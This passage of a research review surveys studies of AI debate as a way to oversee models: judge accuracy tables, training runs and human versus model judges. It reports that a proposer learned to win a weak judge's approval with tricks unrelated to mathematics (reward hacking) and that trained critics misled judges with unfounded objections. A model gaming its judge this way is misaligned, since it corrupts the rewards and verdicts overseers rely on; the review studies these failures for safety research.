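| Task | Debater and judge | Judge sees solution only | With a consultant | With a debate |
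|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
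| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate was significantly better than consultancy in five of the eight rows. The mathematics results look weaker when compared with those of a judge that saw only the solution. With the gpt-oss models, debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points, but only because the consultant made the judge worse. The judge did just as well with no arguments as it did with debate.

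Where debate helped on code and puzzles, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than with consultancy, while the share of right solutions they rejected hardly changed. This matters for training because accepting a wrong solution trains the model to produce more like it, whereas rejecting a right one withholds a reward.

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic has a "usable advantage". This requires the critic to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge to check what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

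In an invented example, a proposer writes 100 solutions, 70 right and 30 wrong. The judge alone accepts 63 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, so 78 of its verdicts are correct and its macro-F1 is 0.71. The critic also endorses 63 of the right solutions but only 6 of the wrong ones, so it is correct 87 times and its macro-F1 is 0.85. If the judge adopts the critic's opinions, its correct verdicts rise from 78 to 87, and the number of wrong solutions that earn a reward falls from 15 to 6. The judge would stay at 78 if the critic also endorsed 15 of the wrong solutions, or if the judge ignored the critic, however good the critic was.

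The researchers tested the condition on the programming tasks by replacing the smaller Qwen judge with a stronger one, the model that had written the solutions and criticisms. The judge's score with a consultant rose from 0.692 to 0.805, but its score with a debate barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge could already find most of the errors itself. Simplifying the smaller judge's instructions also cut the advantage, to 7.3 points, again because the judge did better with a consultant.

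The condition fits these results, but it rests on five pairs of models in the original paper, and the researchers call it a hypothesis. It also doesn't account for the fact that two judges with the same score may make different mistakes. A critic no more accurate than the judge could still help by catching errors the judge missed, provided the judge could tell which of them was right when they disagreed. All the critics and judges here came from the same families of models, so they probably shared many errors. A person and a model may share fewer, in which case a critic could help an equally accurate person.

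The second half of the condition is harder to establish. In the pairs that gained from debate, the judge worked through the problem for itself in most of the transcripts the researchers reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts on code without a critic, but in 16 to 31 per cent with one. The results in the June post are less favourable even to the better judges. The judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identifies) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the fall reflects harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues still concluded that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion.

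Julian Michael, a co-author of several earlier debate studies, objected in the discussion of the post that this was a "scaffolded grader" and not adversarial debate, since the critic was free to agree. He also suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debate was not adversarial, but replied with plain accuracies, on which debate still beat consultancy in the same five rows, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. Relying on the critic's opinion is safe for a judge only while the critic has no reason to mislead it, and training against an opponent can create such a reason.

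### Better answers from a worse judge

Wells and colleagues trained both a proposer, which solved competition mathematics problems, and a critic, which received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected the solution. Both were the same version of Qwen3-30B, and the main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, they trained one proposer with the judge but no critic, and another with rewards based on the correct answers. They expected the first to give the lowest accuracy and the second the highest.

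With the weak judge, the results came out in that order. Proposers became more accurate in every condition, and the accuracy of those trained by debate fell between that of the two comparison runs. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, all the methods did about equally well, probably because that judge could recognise nearly every correct solution from the start.

In the longer of two debate formats, however, the weak judge's agreement with the correct answers fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to persuade the judge with unfounded objections. The stronger judge's agreement also fell, but more slowly and by less.

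The proposer kept improving because the training used relative rewards. For each problem, Wells and colleagues ran eight debates and compared each proposer's reward with the average of the eight. The training therefore favours right solutions whenever they earn more than wrong ones, whatever the general level of reward. Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of right solutions and 40 per cent of wrong ones, and after some training accepts only 30 and 10 per cent. It now rejects most right solutions, but they still have a better chance than wrong ones, so the proposer still learns to be right. If the judge accepted both at the same rate, the proposer could no longer learn from the reward.

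Wells and colleagues blamed the judge's decline on the rules of their debate, under which the critic gained nothing by being honest and always had the last word. They called the results "signs-of-life" and advised caution because they showed a single set of runs and had worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic.

### The Google DeepMind training study

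A larger experiment in August 2026 found that a critic could also keep the judge reliable. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. They left the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, unchanged throughout. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The trained model began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

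As in the study by Wells and colleagues, one model played both proposer and critic, reasoning in private in each role before writing a visible response. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on whether the proposer's final answer was correct. The proposer's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest, so if six of the eight verdicts were favourable, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers compared this with two kinds of training without a critic. In the baseline, the judge assessed the answer after reading only the solution. In the second kind, a program compared the final answer with the correct one, which gave a rough estimate of how well the model could do with a perfect reward. Only this second kind used correct answers in training.

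Kenton and colleagues defined reward hacking as a fall in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Here TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0. The judge in the earlier example, which accepted 63 of 70 right solutions and 15 of 30 wrong ones, has an MCC of 0.44. If the proposer learned to make its wrong solutions convincing enough that the judge accepted 27 of the 30, the proposer's average reward would rise from 0.78 to 0.90, and the judge would still be right 66 times out of 100. But the judge would accept 90% of both right and wrong solutions, so its MCC would be 0.

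Something like this happened in the baseline, where the reward kept rising while the accuracy of the answers rose, peaked and then declined. The judge's MCC fell steadily, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The proposer had found ways to win approval that had nothing to do with mathematics, and one of them appeared in about 90 per cent of its solutions by the time training was 30 per cent complete.

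With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the accuracy of the answers levelled off without falling.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate gained 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the baseline and training on correct answers, or 45 per cent of the performance gap. Khan and colleagues had applied this measure to the judge's accuracy rather than, as here, to that of the model being trained.

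The researchers considered the stability more important than the extra two points. A developer who has the correct answers could stop training the baseline at its peak and lose little. On tasks where no correct answers are available, the rising reward would look like progress, and the developer would have no sign that the model's work was getting worse.

The evidence for stability is weaker because the proposer in a debate had less opportunity to learn how to fool the judge in a given number of steps, which may explain some of the delay in reward hacking. To keep training with two players steady, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value. Only about half of each batch trained the proposer. The peak accuracy figures also combine four debate runs with different settings, three baseline runs and a single run on correct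 answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation overstates how certain the difference is, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

### Weaker judges, longer debates and word limits

To see whether a weaker judge would depend more on the debate, the researchers stopped Flash Lite from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. Training without a critic then went wrong much sooner. A critique helped, and letting the proposer reply helped further, although the reply had brought no advantage with the normal judge. With both, the model became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a critique alone. The comparison between critique alone and critique with a reply is less open to doubt about the learning rate, since both formats had two players.

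It also differs from Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals made no difference to the judge's verdicts. They had warned that this result might not carry over to training, where speeches can change what the debaters learn even if they seldom change a verdict.

The benefits depended on keeping critiques short. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge unless something restrains it. But a critic may be unable to explain a subtle error in 150 words, so the limit can also keep the judge from getting information it needs.

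A critic instructed that its first duty was to the truth and that it should confirm correct solutions behaved, after training, just like a critic told to attack. Proposers told to give wrong answers also stopped following their instructions during training. They became about as accurate as the other proposers, because it was easier to win with right answers.

These results fit with those of Wells and colleagues better than the two titles suggest. In both studies, debate produced better answers than training without a critic when the judge was weaker than the debaters. Critics in both studies also learned to mislead the judge when they could. The studies disagree mainly over whether the judge stays reliable. Kenton and colleagues attribute this disagreement partly to the earlier study's easier problems. That study's model could solve most of them at the start, so Wells and colleagues had to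 limit its private reasoning to leave room for improvement. The strict word limits and the more capable judge are also likely reasons, but nobody has varied these features one at a time.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic did no better than no critic. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found almost the reverse. The researchers imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and up to 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting those that did best with a weak judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic corrected this, but selecting better critiques produced no further measurable gain.

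Gould and colleagues used only 28 questions, and selection can't reproduce the way a model in training can learn a tactic on one problem and use it on all the others. Kenton and colleagues found signs that this happens easily. Rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from correct answers did. They suggest that a judge's errors may be similar across problems, while each problem needs its own mathematics. A fixed critic might cope with selection but fail once the proposer has learned a tactic that works on every problem.

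### If the judge were a person

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong training against any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", will find and exploit its flaws unless something prevents it. If they are right, training against human judges would also exploit flaws, but different ones. They describe many of the critic's attempts to sway Flash Lite as silly and superficial, and a person might well have dismissed them. Training on human verdicts would have reinforced whatever tactics work on people, and an experiment with Flash Lite can't show what those are.

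Unlike these judges, people can also learn as they judge. Flash Lite judged each solution separately and was never updated, so it could see the same trick thousands of times without becoming more likely to catch it. A person who read a few hundred solutions would probably notice the repetition. This advantage would shrink if each person judged only a few debates, and it would disappear if developers trained a model on human verdicts and then stopped updating it. Such a model could have faults of its own in addition to those it learned from people. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats the training of judges as part of the debate's design, so its requirement that the design be robust to human error covers that training too.

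One result suggests that persuading the judge of the truth may be difficult in itself. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the correct answers, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well. When they instead rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change. A human judge could make debate work better than it did here by following good explanations more readily, or worse by holding on to a first impression.

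Kenton and colleagues list the ways their set-up differs from human oversight. Their judge and debaters had similar designs and learned from similar data, whereas a gap between people and superhuman AI may cause different kinds of failure. They add that the set-up may still be realistic if developers use older models to judge newer ones. They used mathematics tasks, and expect a model judge to find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that only seems sound when a task involves values or has no agreed answer.

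Wells and colleagues now think that developers may prefer to use the most capable model available as judge, even if it is no weaker than the debaters. Developers would still need people to check the judge. In their view, developers could be confident only on tasks where people can judge the small claims a debate reduces to, because human verdicts on those claims would be the standard for training the judge. They suggest that studying human judges with AI assistance may be a better way to learn about people supervising stronger systems. They also say they know of no accepted answer on how much people should be involved.

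People would also remain as auditors in Brown-Cohen and Kenton's plan, but auditing is difficult without correct answers. The researchers in the mathematics experiment had those answers, so they knew that the baseline had failed. An auditor of open-ended research would have only the work, the debates and a rising reward. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that experiments on such tasks could use a more powerful model in place of the missing answers, which would make that model the standard for evaluating the judge.

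## Model judges given human beliefs: the 2025 study of Covid-19 claims

Human judges in the reading-comprehension studies had no prior opinion about the answer, because they hadn't read the story. People who judge debates on public questions usually have one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) therefore ran debates about Covid-19, on which many people hold firm views. They also tried to build model judges that resembled the people in the study. Each of these "persona judges" was a language model instructed to act as one particular participant, whereas earlier model judges had stood in for people in general.

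### The participants and the claims

The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They invited English speakers living in the United States who had said they were for or against Covid vaccines, and 650 people completed a survey about their background, politics and beliefs. The researchers classed participants as sceptical if they believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work, and as mainstream if their beliefs followed the scientific consensus. After removing people who gave unclear answers or rushed the work, they had 68 judges, 34 in each group.

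The judges assessed 121 claims from Check-COVID, a public collection of statements that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o screened the collection for claims that would sound plausible whether true or false and for which a reader's existing beliefs might matter. The researchers then chose the final set by hand.

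Each judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Three rounds of debate or consultancy followed, with copies of GPT-4o as the debaters and consultants. The judge wrote a question or comment after each round, then gave a final verdict, a new confidence and a reason. The debaters and consultants could cite web pages, including unreliable ones, but the judge saw only their arguments. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and they lasted about 11 minutes on average.

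The first verdict shows how the same person judged the same claim without help. It is a cleaner baseline for measuring what the arguments changed than Khan and colleagues' baseline for human judges, which came from a separate set of questions.

### What the arguments did to people's verdicts

| Human judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
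| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate made the judges 6.9 percentage points more accurate overall, and consultancy made them 1.3 points less accurate. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and only 4.7 points (not statistically significant, p = 0.2) for sceptical ones. Both groups gained about seven points from debate, but consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate.

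The sceptical judges also seem to have been more sceptical of the AI than the mainstream judges were. According to the published counts, sceptical judges sided with the consultant in 82 per cent of sessions when it was right and 53 per cent when it was wrong. For mainstream judges, the figures were 86 per cent and 71 per cent. When a mainstream judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge ended with the right answer only 39.5 per cent of the time.

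Debate worked better than consultancy for mainstream judges almost entirely because they kept more of their right answers. They abandoned a right first answer in 20 debates, compared with 52 consultancies, where no opponent gave them a reason to resist a bad argument. They corrected a wrong first answer about equally often, in 36 debates and 35 consultancies.

In debates, people who began with a wrong answer corrected it 61.5 per cent of the time when their confidence was below 40, but only 33.3 per cent when it was above 70. This gives some support to Irving and colleagues' worry about falsehoods the judge already believes. However, the two groups' first answers were almost equally accurate, so general scepticism about Covid had little effect on whether someone was wrong about these specific claims. The study is therefore a milder test of prejudice than the division into groups suggests.

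One consultancy shows how an argument can appeal to an existing belief. A sceptical judge at first correctly accepted that air conditioning had carried droplets containing the virus. The consultant argued that the main problem was poor ventilation. The judge asked sensible questions about recirculated air, then switched to the wrong answer with a confidence of 100, remarking, "i think the spread of covid was over rated".

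Other mistakes are harder to blame on the judge. One debate was about whether men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure. The answer key marked this claim false, but the honest debater conceded that men may produce more antibodies at first and argued that women's last longer. The judge treated this as a change of subject and sided with the other debater. As in some of the failed debates that Kenton and colleagues read, the verdict depended on how to interpret the question.

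The researchers also measured calibration with the Brier score, the average of

(c − o)²,

where c is the judge's confidence as a fraction and o is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who always reported a confidence of 50 would score 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. These figures are approximate, because some judges gave confidences well below 50 for the answer they had chosen. Someone who answers "true" with a confidence of 20 probably means that it is a weak guess, but the formula treats it as an 80 per cent belief in "false".

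Differences between the judges also weaken the comparison between debate and consultancy. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice. Their first answers were only slightly more accurate, so they didn't know much more about Covid, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. A later version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of claims about climate change and reports an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

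### How to build a persona judge

The researchers turned a participant into a persona judge in four steps.

1. They took the participant's answers from the recruitment survey.
2. They inserted the personal details into a description addressed to the model, which began with age, gender and the type of place where the person grew up. It went on to politics, income, ethnicity, language, education and religion.
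3. They added 13 questions about Covid with the participant's yes-or-no answers. These covered, for example, whether the virus was man-made, whether masks protect people and whether the drug hydroxychloroquine works.
4. They added instructions for judging and gave the whole text to GPT-4o. The model questioned the debaters or consultant between rounds, then gave a verdict and a confidence.

In this procedure, the model has to infer from a short profile how a person like the participant would respond to an argument. It isn't trained for the task, and it sees neither examples of how the participant reasons nor the participant's first answer to the claim under debate.

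The instructions for judging also make the imitation harder. The persona judge had to keep an "analytical and objective tone", challenge logical fallacies and treat evidence as verified only if it came with a source. Few people judge that way without being told to. The sceptic in the air-conditioning session asked, "how long does covid live airborne?" In another session, a persona judge with sceptical beliefs sounded more like an expert when it asked a consultant for "comparative data or benchmarks from other vaccines or studies".

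The persona experiment had two versions. In the private version, the debaters knew nothing about the judge. In the public version, they received the judge's profile and instructions to use it to their advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports that models tend to prefer defending the position that suits the judge's persona, even when they previously held a different one. Rahman and colleagues assigned the positions, so the debaters in their study could adapt only their arguments.

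### More accurate than the people they imitated

With debate, persona judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time in the public version and 77.3 per cent in the private one, compared with 70.1 per cent for human judges. Model judges without a persona did about as well as people, with GPT-4o scoring 69.8 per cent and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scoring 70.7 per cent. Every type of judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy, so the model judges again ranked the two protocols as people did.

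The private version gives the fairer comparison, because the debaters who argued before human judges knew nothing about their judges either. Nobody has shown people the tailored debates that produced the 78.5 per cent figure. Rahman and colleagues suggest this as future work, and it would usefully test Irving and Askell's fear that debaters will win by flattering the judge. Tailored arguments did not mislead the persona judges, but it's unclear whether those judges had the prejudices that flattery works on.

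It is also unclear whether the personas caused the improvement over the plain GPT-4o judge. The persona judges' instructions include rules about verified evidence that the plain judge's instructions lack. Requiring sources might help a judge catch more false claims with or without a persona. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the plain judge the same rules, or by giving the persona judges only the profile.

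Rahman and colleagues conclude that persona judges provide more reliable oversight than the corresponding people. That is a reasonable reading for a developer who only wants correct verdicts on claims like these. But the researchers also introduced the personas to "emulate human judgment realistically", and for that purpose the extra accuracy is a flaw. Judges that emulated people faithfully would match their accuracy of 70.1 per cent and be wrong about the same claims. Someone who used the persona judges to predict people's performance in these debates would expect about 22 mistakes in 100 instead of 30.

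Matching the average human score would not be enough either. Qwen2.5-7B came within a point of it, but this does not show that a small language model thinks about Covid as these participants did. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) makes the general point that models built to imitate individuals, often called digital twins, can match people at one level, such as group averages, and fail at another.

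### Whether the personas agreed with people

The researchers also ran the claims that people had judged past the model judges, and counted how often the two verdicts matched.

| Human judges | Agreement with GPT-4o, no persona | Agreement with persona judge |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all | 67.9% | 66.1% |
| Debate, mainstream | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| Debate, sceptical | 70.4% | 64.8% |
| Consultancy, all | 52.2% | 64.7% |
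| Consultancy, mainstream | 53.7% | 67.4% |
| Consultancy, sceptical | 50.7% | 62.0% |

Two judges guessing at random would agree half the time. Rahman and colleagues infer that in consultancy a model needs a persona to judge as people do, but in debate it does not.

The debate figures give little evidence that the model judges resembled the human ones. People were right in 70.1 per cent of debates, so a list of the correct answers would have agreed with them more often than either model judge did. People changed roughly a quarter of their verdicts during a debate, so repeating each person's first answer would have matched their final one about 74 per cent of the time. Adding a persona did not raise agreement overall. Among sceptics, whose views the persona should have helped the model to imitate, agreement fell by 5.6 points, although with 216 sessions a difference of that size could be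 chance.

For a stand-in, the most important question is whether it makes the same mistakes as people. The published figures allow an estimate. If people are right with frequency h, the model with frequency m, and they agree with frequency A, then the share of claims that both get wrong is

(1 + A − h − m) / 2.

People gave the wrong verdict in about 30 out of 100 debates. If the accuracy and agreement figures describe the same sessions, GPT-4o without a persona was also wrong in 14 of those 30, and the persona judge in only 9. Giving the model a person's beliefs seems to have made it worse at reproducing people's errors. A researcher using either judge to find which false arguments mislead people would have missed most of them, and more with the persona judge.

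Some of the shared errors probably don't come from imitation. If the two model judges had made their errors independently of the human judges, the plain judge would have shared about 9 of the 30 mistakes and the persona judge about 7. Shared errors beyond those numbers could come from claims that are hard for everyone or whose official answers are doubtful.

In consultancy, the persona did raise agreement with people's verdicts, by 12.5 points to 64.7 per cent. But people sided with their consultant in 73 per cent of sessions, so a model that always believed a consultant arguing the same side would have agreed with them more often than the persona judges did. The persona may have made GPT-4o more willing to believe the consultant without making it respond to particular arguments as the participant had. To test this, the researchers would need to compare agreement separately for consultants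 who were right and consultants who were wrong, and check whether each person's own persona predicted their verdicts better than someone else's did.

### What other persona research has found

Research outside debate gives reasons to expect models to imitate people poorly. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) summarises several results. Across 164 outcomes, the answers of digital twins had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of the people they copied. Personal characteristics of the kind used in personas explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in how people label text. Models also could not play personas that perform worse than they do, which may be why the persona judges outscored the participants.

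*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict individuals' personality scores. Many had a low average error simply because their predictions stayed close to typical scores. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. *Debatable Intelligence Benchmarking LLM Judges via Debate Speech* (2025) studied how models rate debate speeches. It found that larger models came close to individual human judgments in some respects but differed substantially from people in their overall behaviour.

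Richer profiles might improve the personas. *PersonaTwin* (Chen, Lalor and colleagues, 2025) combined demographic details with data on people's behaviour and psychological traits, and reported simulations about as faithful as those in its best-case comparison. The Covid personas contained no record of behaviour, so they may have fallen short of what the method can do. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), however, argues that richer personas still fail to reproduce individuals.

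### What the model already knew

GPT-4o may have known many of the answers before the debates began, because Check-COVID had been public since 2023 and newspapers and journals had discussed its claims at length. Telling a model that it believes masks are useless doesn't remove what it has learned about masks. A sceptical human participant doesn't have that knowledge to rely on when an argument is faulty.

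Prior knowledge alone can't explain why the persona judges did better than plain GPT-4o, since both were the same model. But prior knowledge does make it hard to tell what either learned from the debate. The human judges gave a verdict before reading any arguments, while the persona judges were asked for one only after the last round, so there is no measure of how far a debate moved a persona from its starting belief. That shift was the main subject of the human study. In extra tests of judges without personas, the researchers note that Qwen2.5-7B "sometimes" did better with a debate than with no arguments, which suggests that it often did not.

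A better test would compare each persona judge's first verdict, given before the debate, with that of the matching person. If the two differed, the profile would have failed to give the model that person's beliefs, and the model's final verdict would be weak evidence of how the person responds to debate. If they matched, the test could show whether the same arguments changed both verdicts. The 2026 comparison by Carro and colleagues recorded such initial beliefs and also included models with injected beliefs.

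## The 2026 comparison in which debate helped people more than models

Rahman and colleagues asked people what they believed before a debate, but asked their persona judges only afterwards. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a study in which they asked both people and models what they believed before and after a debate. They kept 507 responses from people and collected more than 75,000 decisions from language models. They concluded that debate is a promising way for people to supervise AI, but doubted that weaker models benefit in the same way.

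The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. They had no hidden text to draw on, so their only advantages were what they already knew and how well they argued.

### A hundred claims about unfamiliar technology

The researchers chose ten topics in science and technology that they expected most people to know little about, including nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. For each topic they wrote a true and a false general statement, then pairs of true and false specific statements, 100 pairs in all. For supersonic aircraft, the false general statement was that nobody has built one that flies reliably at or above the speed of sound. In one of the specific pairs, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government paid for research into them and then decided they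 weren't viable. Each false specific statement fits the false general one, so people who believe the general one should get the specific question wrong more often.

Carro and colleagues recruited people through Prolific. Each person chose between the two general statements, then between two specific ones, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read three rounds of debate or consultancy and usually chose between the same specific statements again. The researchers aimed for similar numbers of people with true and false general beliefs, so about half of the first answers should have been right.

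The debaters had to argue consistently from their side's general statement. In the supersonic debate, one debater cited Concorde, and the other had to maintain that no reliable supersonic airliner existed. Without this rule, a debater defending the false answer could have admitted that Concorde flew and disputed only the ban, so the rule probably made some false answers easier to reject. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts check them.

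### What debate did for people

The published tables account for 493 of the 507 responses. The counts of changed answers below follow from the published percentages.

| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – | – |
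| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

The main result, the rise from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = .028). Of the 23 people who changed their answer, 19 changed it from wrong to right.

The size of the gain is less certain. This group happened to start about ten points lower than the others, at 41 per cent, and guessing again would bring it closer to 50. Guessing can't explain the whole gain, because only 13 or 14 of the 23 changes would then have been corrections. But it could have made the gain look larger than it would be in another sample.

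The last two conditions provide a check, because people answered after the debate and before any discussion. Accuracy rose by 11.0 points in one and 3.8 in the other, and neither rise was significant after correction. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 people rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent, with 58 changing from a wrong answer to a right one and 25 from right to wrong. A simple test on those totals gives p < .001, so the benefit to people seems real, but closer to 10 points than 16.

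People's final accuracy was still low. With 92 judges, 57.6 per cent is not reliably better than a coin flip, although the combined figure is. In the main condition, the accuracy of judges who began with a false general belief rose from 20 per cent before the debate to only 44.4 per cent after it.

Consultancy changed more minds than debate did, but at similar rates in both directions. People corrected 41 per cent of their wrong answers after consultancy and 35 per cent after debate. They abandoned 44 per cent of their right answers after consultancy and only 11 per cent after debate. Debate had the advantage because people kept more of their right answers, as the mainstream judges did in the Covid study. Average confidence rose by 16 points after consultancy, with no improvement in accuracy, and by 10 points after debate.

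In the third condition, people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about another claim on the same topic. They did about as well as people who were asked about the claim they had read about, and Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate transfers to related claims. The evidence for this is thin, because the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better, and accuracy in the third condition, at 58.4 per cent, was not significantly above chance.

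### What it did for models

The researchers first tested models without telling them what to believe. Most of the models judged each debate twice, once with the arguments in each order. The last two columns are again calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (main condition) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
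| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 18% | 10% |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly (p = .044). Gemini 3 Flash changed six wrong answers to right ones and no right answers to wrong ones, but six changes are too few to be conclusive. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate, though the decline narrowly missed significance (p = .068). Its accuracy also fell with a consultant, from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent (p = .041).

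Three small open models did worse after a debate. Google's Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from 74.4 to 62.8 per cent, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2 to 58.6 per cent. Only Gemma's fall was significant.

Much of Gemma's fall in accuracy came from favouring whichever argument it read first. It was right 67.7 per cent of the time when the correct side came first and 27.3 per cent when it came second, so it sided with the first argument in about 70 per cent of debates. Llama did so about as often. The debate introduced this source of error, because before it there were no arguments to put in order. This is a failure to judge debates, but a narrower one than being unable to follow arguments.

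### The effect of starting accuracy

People had far more room to improve than the commercial models. Gemini 3 Flash could have gained at most 7 points, while people in the main condition could have gained almost 59. A judge who starts with many right answers also has more of them to lose. If s is the share of answers that are right before the debate, c the share of wrong answers that the judge corrects, and a the share of right answers that the judge abandons, then

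change in accuracy = (1 − s)c − sa.

For people in the main condition, c was 0.35 and a was 0.11, so the formula gives their gain of 16 points. A judge with the same c and a who started at 85 per cent would have lost almost 4 points. At these rates, debate helps judges who start below about 77 per cent and harms those who start above it. GPT-4o lost 1.5 points, but with its own rates it would have gained about 15 if it had started where people did.

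These calculations are illustrative, because the rates would probably change with the starting point. People who knew enough to start at 85 per cent would be less likely to abandon their right answers, and their remaining mistakes might be harder to correct. Still, the table offers little support for the idea that people responded to the arguments better than the commercial models did. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash corrected a larger share of their mistakes than people did and abandoned almost none of their right answers. Claude Sonnet 4, the exception, abandoned right answers about as often as people did and corrected wrong ones only half as often.

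The same problem arises whenever researchers compare percentages that can't go above 100. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* explains that an apparent difference between two effects can disappear when researchers measure them on another scale. *Discourse on measurement* gives an example from memory research, in which equal changes in a memory's strength produce unequal changes in how often people recall it.

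The gains can also be measured in odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Debate multiplied people's odds by 1.9 in the main condition and by 1.5 across the three groups. It multiplied Gemini 3 Flash's odds by 1.8 and GPT-5.2's by 1.7, so the two models that improved gained about as much as people did on this scale. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma still did worse with debate, since changing the scale can't turn a loss into a gain.

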